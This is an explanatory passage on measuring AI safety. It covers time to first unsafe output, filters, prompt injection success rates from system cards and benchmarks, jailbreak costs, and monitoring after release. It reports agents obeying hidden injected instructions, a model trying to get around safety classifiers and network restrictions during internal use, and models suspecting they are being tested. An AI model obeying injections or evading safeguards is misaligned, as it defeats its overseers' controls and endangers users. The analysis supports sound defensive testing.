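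Routing a request to another model also replaces the first model's p with the second's. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on how it tested the model) found that Opus 5 scored slightly worse on some alignment measures when the older Opus 4.8 answered blocked requests. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable. A tester should measure T on the model that will answer the request.

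In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks can't confirm this, because a classifier blocks less both when it raises fewer false alarms and when it misses more harmful requests.

### What a filter does to T

An output filter withholds outputs that it flags. If it catches a fraction c of a prompt's unsafe outputs, independently from one sample to the next, each draw delivers an unsafe output with probability p × (1 − c). The average number of draws before one reaches the user is then:

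mean T with the filter = 1 / (p × (1 − c))

A filter that catches a fraction c of unsafe outputs lengthens T by a factor of 1/(1 − c), which is 10 if it catches 90% and 100 if it catches 99%.

Here c has to be the filter's catch rate for the specific prompt. Suppose every prompt in a set has p = 1%, and the filter catches 90% of unsafe outputs overall. If it catches 90% for each prompt, the mean of T rises from 100 to 1,000 for every prompt. If it instead catches all unsafe outputs for nine prompts in ten and none for the rest, T doesn't change for the rest. Within 1,000 draws per prompt, the even filter lets an unsafe output through for 63% of prompts, and the uneven one for only 10%. But anyone who finds a prompt for which the filter catches nothing can use it as if there were no filter, and can share it with others.

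Anthropic's tests of prompt injection show how much a safeguard's effectiveness can vary. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads, such as a web page. Here, an unsafe output means that the agent obeys the instruction. Shade, an automated attacker, made 200 attempts at each scenario. The safeguard was a set of probes that inspect incoming material before the agent acts on it, and the arithmetic is the same as for a filter on outputs.

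| Model and task | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios with a success, without and with probes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, with thinking | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13 and 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, without thinking | 17.44%, 4.11% | 38 and 26 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use, without thinking | 6.21%, 3.75% | 9 and 9 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use, without thinking | 0.39%, 0.43% | 1 and 1 of 14 |

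For Opus 4.8 on computer use, the probes stopped about 40% of the successful attempts but left the number of broken scenarios unchanged. In the last row, all the successes came from a single scenario, where 11 of 200 attempts succeeded without probes and 12 of 200 with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to noise. The overall rate of 0.39% corresponds to a mean T of about 256 attempts, but the mean for that scenario was roughly 18, with or without the probes.

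A second safeguard helps most if it catches what the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of unsafe outputs together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. For agents that use a browser, Anthropic combined the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, Opus 5 with thinking followed 3.7% of injections. With both layers, it followed none in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each. Even if those scenarios were a random sample, the model could still follow an injection within ten attempts in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

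### From incidents a day to clean tests

To judge a release, an operator can start from the number of incidents it would tolerate. If the service produces V outputs a day and the operator tolerates an average of d unsafe ones, the average p can be at most d/V. By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes:

clean tests = 3 × V / d

This is the amount of traffic in which the operator would tolerate three incidents. The table assumes a service with a billion outputs a day, an illustrative round number. The last column changes in proportion to the traffic.

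| Incidents tolerated | Highest average p | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 10 a day | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 a day | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

A model that only just meets the target will almost always fail this test, because one unsafe output is enough to fail. A model has a 90% chance of passing only if its true p is about 1/28 of the highest p the operator would accept.

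If the operator knows that a filter will catch 90% of the model's unsafe outputs, the model's own p can be ten times higher, and 30 million clean outputs are enough for the target of ten incidents a day. But the operator can measure the catch rate only on unsafe outputs, and a clean test produces none. The operator would have to get them elsewhere, such as from a less safe version of the model, and the filter may perform differently on those.

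The test prompts also have to resemble the prompts in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attempt will fail. Even for attempts of the same kind, 6,000 failures only show that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,000.

### Harms that add up and harms that need one output

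A target of ten incidents a day makes sense for harms that add up, such as insults or misleading health advice. For a working cyberattack or serious help with a weapon, one output may be enough to cause great harm, and a low average can hide that risk. Suppose the service meets its target of ten unsafe outputs in a billion, but one person has a prompt with p = 1 in 1,000 and sends it 1,000 times. This adds only one expected unsafe output to the day's total, but the person has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

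For harms of this kind, the operator needs to know the risk at k for the most persistent user it wants to stop, on the worst prompt that user is likely to find. It should base k on how many samples such a user could draw, including through extra accounts.

Anthropic uses different measures for different risks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports, in a summary of Fable's cyber safeguards, that testing had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For misbehaviour during its internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic gives rates. It saw the model try to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, which could still mean nearly 100 cases in a million.

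### What developers publish

The Opus 5 card gives attack success rates by number of attempts on a prompt injection benchmark that Anthropic built with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. All the models used extended thinking. The last column shows what the success rate would be after 15 attempts if every scenario had the same p.

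| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | 15 attempts at a fixed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The actual figures are lower than those in the last column, as expected when risk varies among scenarios, and the gap grows with more attempts. On another Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If p were 4.7% for every attempt in every scenario, the success rate at 100 attempts would be 99%.

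Few developers publish such figures. When the technology news site VentureBeat compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in spring 2026, only Anthropic's showed how attackers' success rate grew with more attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a later OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct prompt injections by GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained. If p were 0.05% in every scenario, it would take 1,386 attempts to reach an even chance of a failure. If all the failures came from one scenario in a hundred, with p = 5%, it would take 14 attempts on that scenario, and the others would never fail.

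Gray Swan's independent public tracker reports how often attackers compromised each model within 15 attacks, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open Nvidia model, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

Anthropic's figures by attempt concern hidden instructions. A different test in the Opus 5 card covers users who ask for harm directly. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reported an average refusal rate of 89%, but that average doesn't show whether the roughly 67 runs without a refusal came from a few requests or from many. The Shade results have a similar gap, since the tables give the number of scenarios with at least one success but not the number of successes in each.

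A model's settings can also affect how often attacks succeed. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with conversations in which the attacker kept adapting. Turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that Cisco's researchers found no such variation reported in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. A published figure may therefore not apply to the settings a customer uses.

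### Whether an unsafe output is a harm

These calculations stop at the first unsafe output, which may be wrong, too vague to use, or a repeat of what anyone can find online. If a share u of the unsafe outputs for a prompt is useful, and usefulness is independent from one output to the next, the mean number of draws until the first useful one is 1/(p × u). With p = 1% and u = 5%, that is 2,000 draws instead of 100. For ordinary users, who give up after a few tries, a test that counts every compliant answer as a harm will therefore exaggerate the danger.

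It is weaker for severe misuse, because the user decides when to stop. Someone who needs a working answer won't stop at the first useless one, and a script can collect 2,000 outputs unattended.

How much persistence helps depends on whether the user can recognise a good answer. Malicious code can be tested by running it. A novice may be unable to tell a correct chemical procedure from a faulty one, so more samples bring more candidates but little help in choosing between them. Stroebl and colleagues found the same limit for programs checked by imperfect tests. An expert could choose correctly but probably needs less help. The time to first unsafe output is therefore a better guide to the danger for cyberattacks than for weapons that are hard to test.

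The point about availability also has some merit. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI reports the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the search failed after more than $14,200, so their cost is censored in the same way as T.

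FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model can try another. If a company makes T a hundred times longer on its own model, the public gains little protection while another model gives the same help for $58. FAR.AI concludes that all developers should meet a minimum standard. Making T longer protects the public more when a model can do more than its competitors, since an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere.

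### Monitoring and recomputing

After release, the operator can check whether its bounds still hold. Each week it could take 1,000 new prompts at random and, for each prompt, draw up to one fewer output than the prompt's bound. If coverage is still 90%, about 100 prompts will produce an unsafe output, and more than 116 will do so only about 4% of the time. But if the operator raises an alarm whenever the count exceeds 116, the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is nearly 90%. The operator should therefore use limits that allow for repeated checks, such as a confidence sequence.

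A new model version, system prompt, reasoning setting, tool, filter or judge calls for a new calculation, even if no alarm has gone off. So does a change in what users ask or how attackers work.

New evidence can also change a model's assessment when none of these has changed. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

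Cisco proposes that developers hold back a new version for review if its attack success rate rises by more than three percentage points in the riskiest categories, or if its single-turn and multi-turn results differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models in Cisco's test exceeded the 15-point limit. The three-point rule needs large samples. If the success rate is 25% and the tester runs 100 conversations on each version, an unchanged model will exceed the three-point limit by chance nearly a third of the time. Reducing that false alarm rate to 5% takes about 1,130 conversations per version, but Cisco's test had about 97 per model.

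Monitoring can also supply the clean outputs that a test before release could not. It uses real prompts, and this matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

But the evidence builds up slowly. An operator that checks a million outputs a day would need 300 days without an unsafe one to support a claim of at most ten incidents a day among a billion daily outputs. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 69 days later. With updates that frequent, the operator would have to restart the count long before day 300, unless it could show that the update had not raised p.
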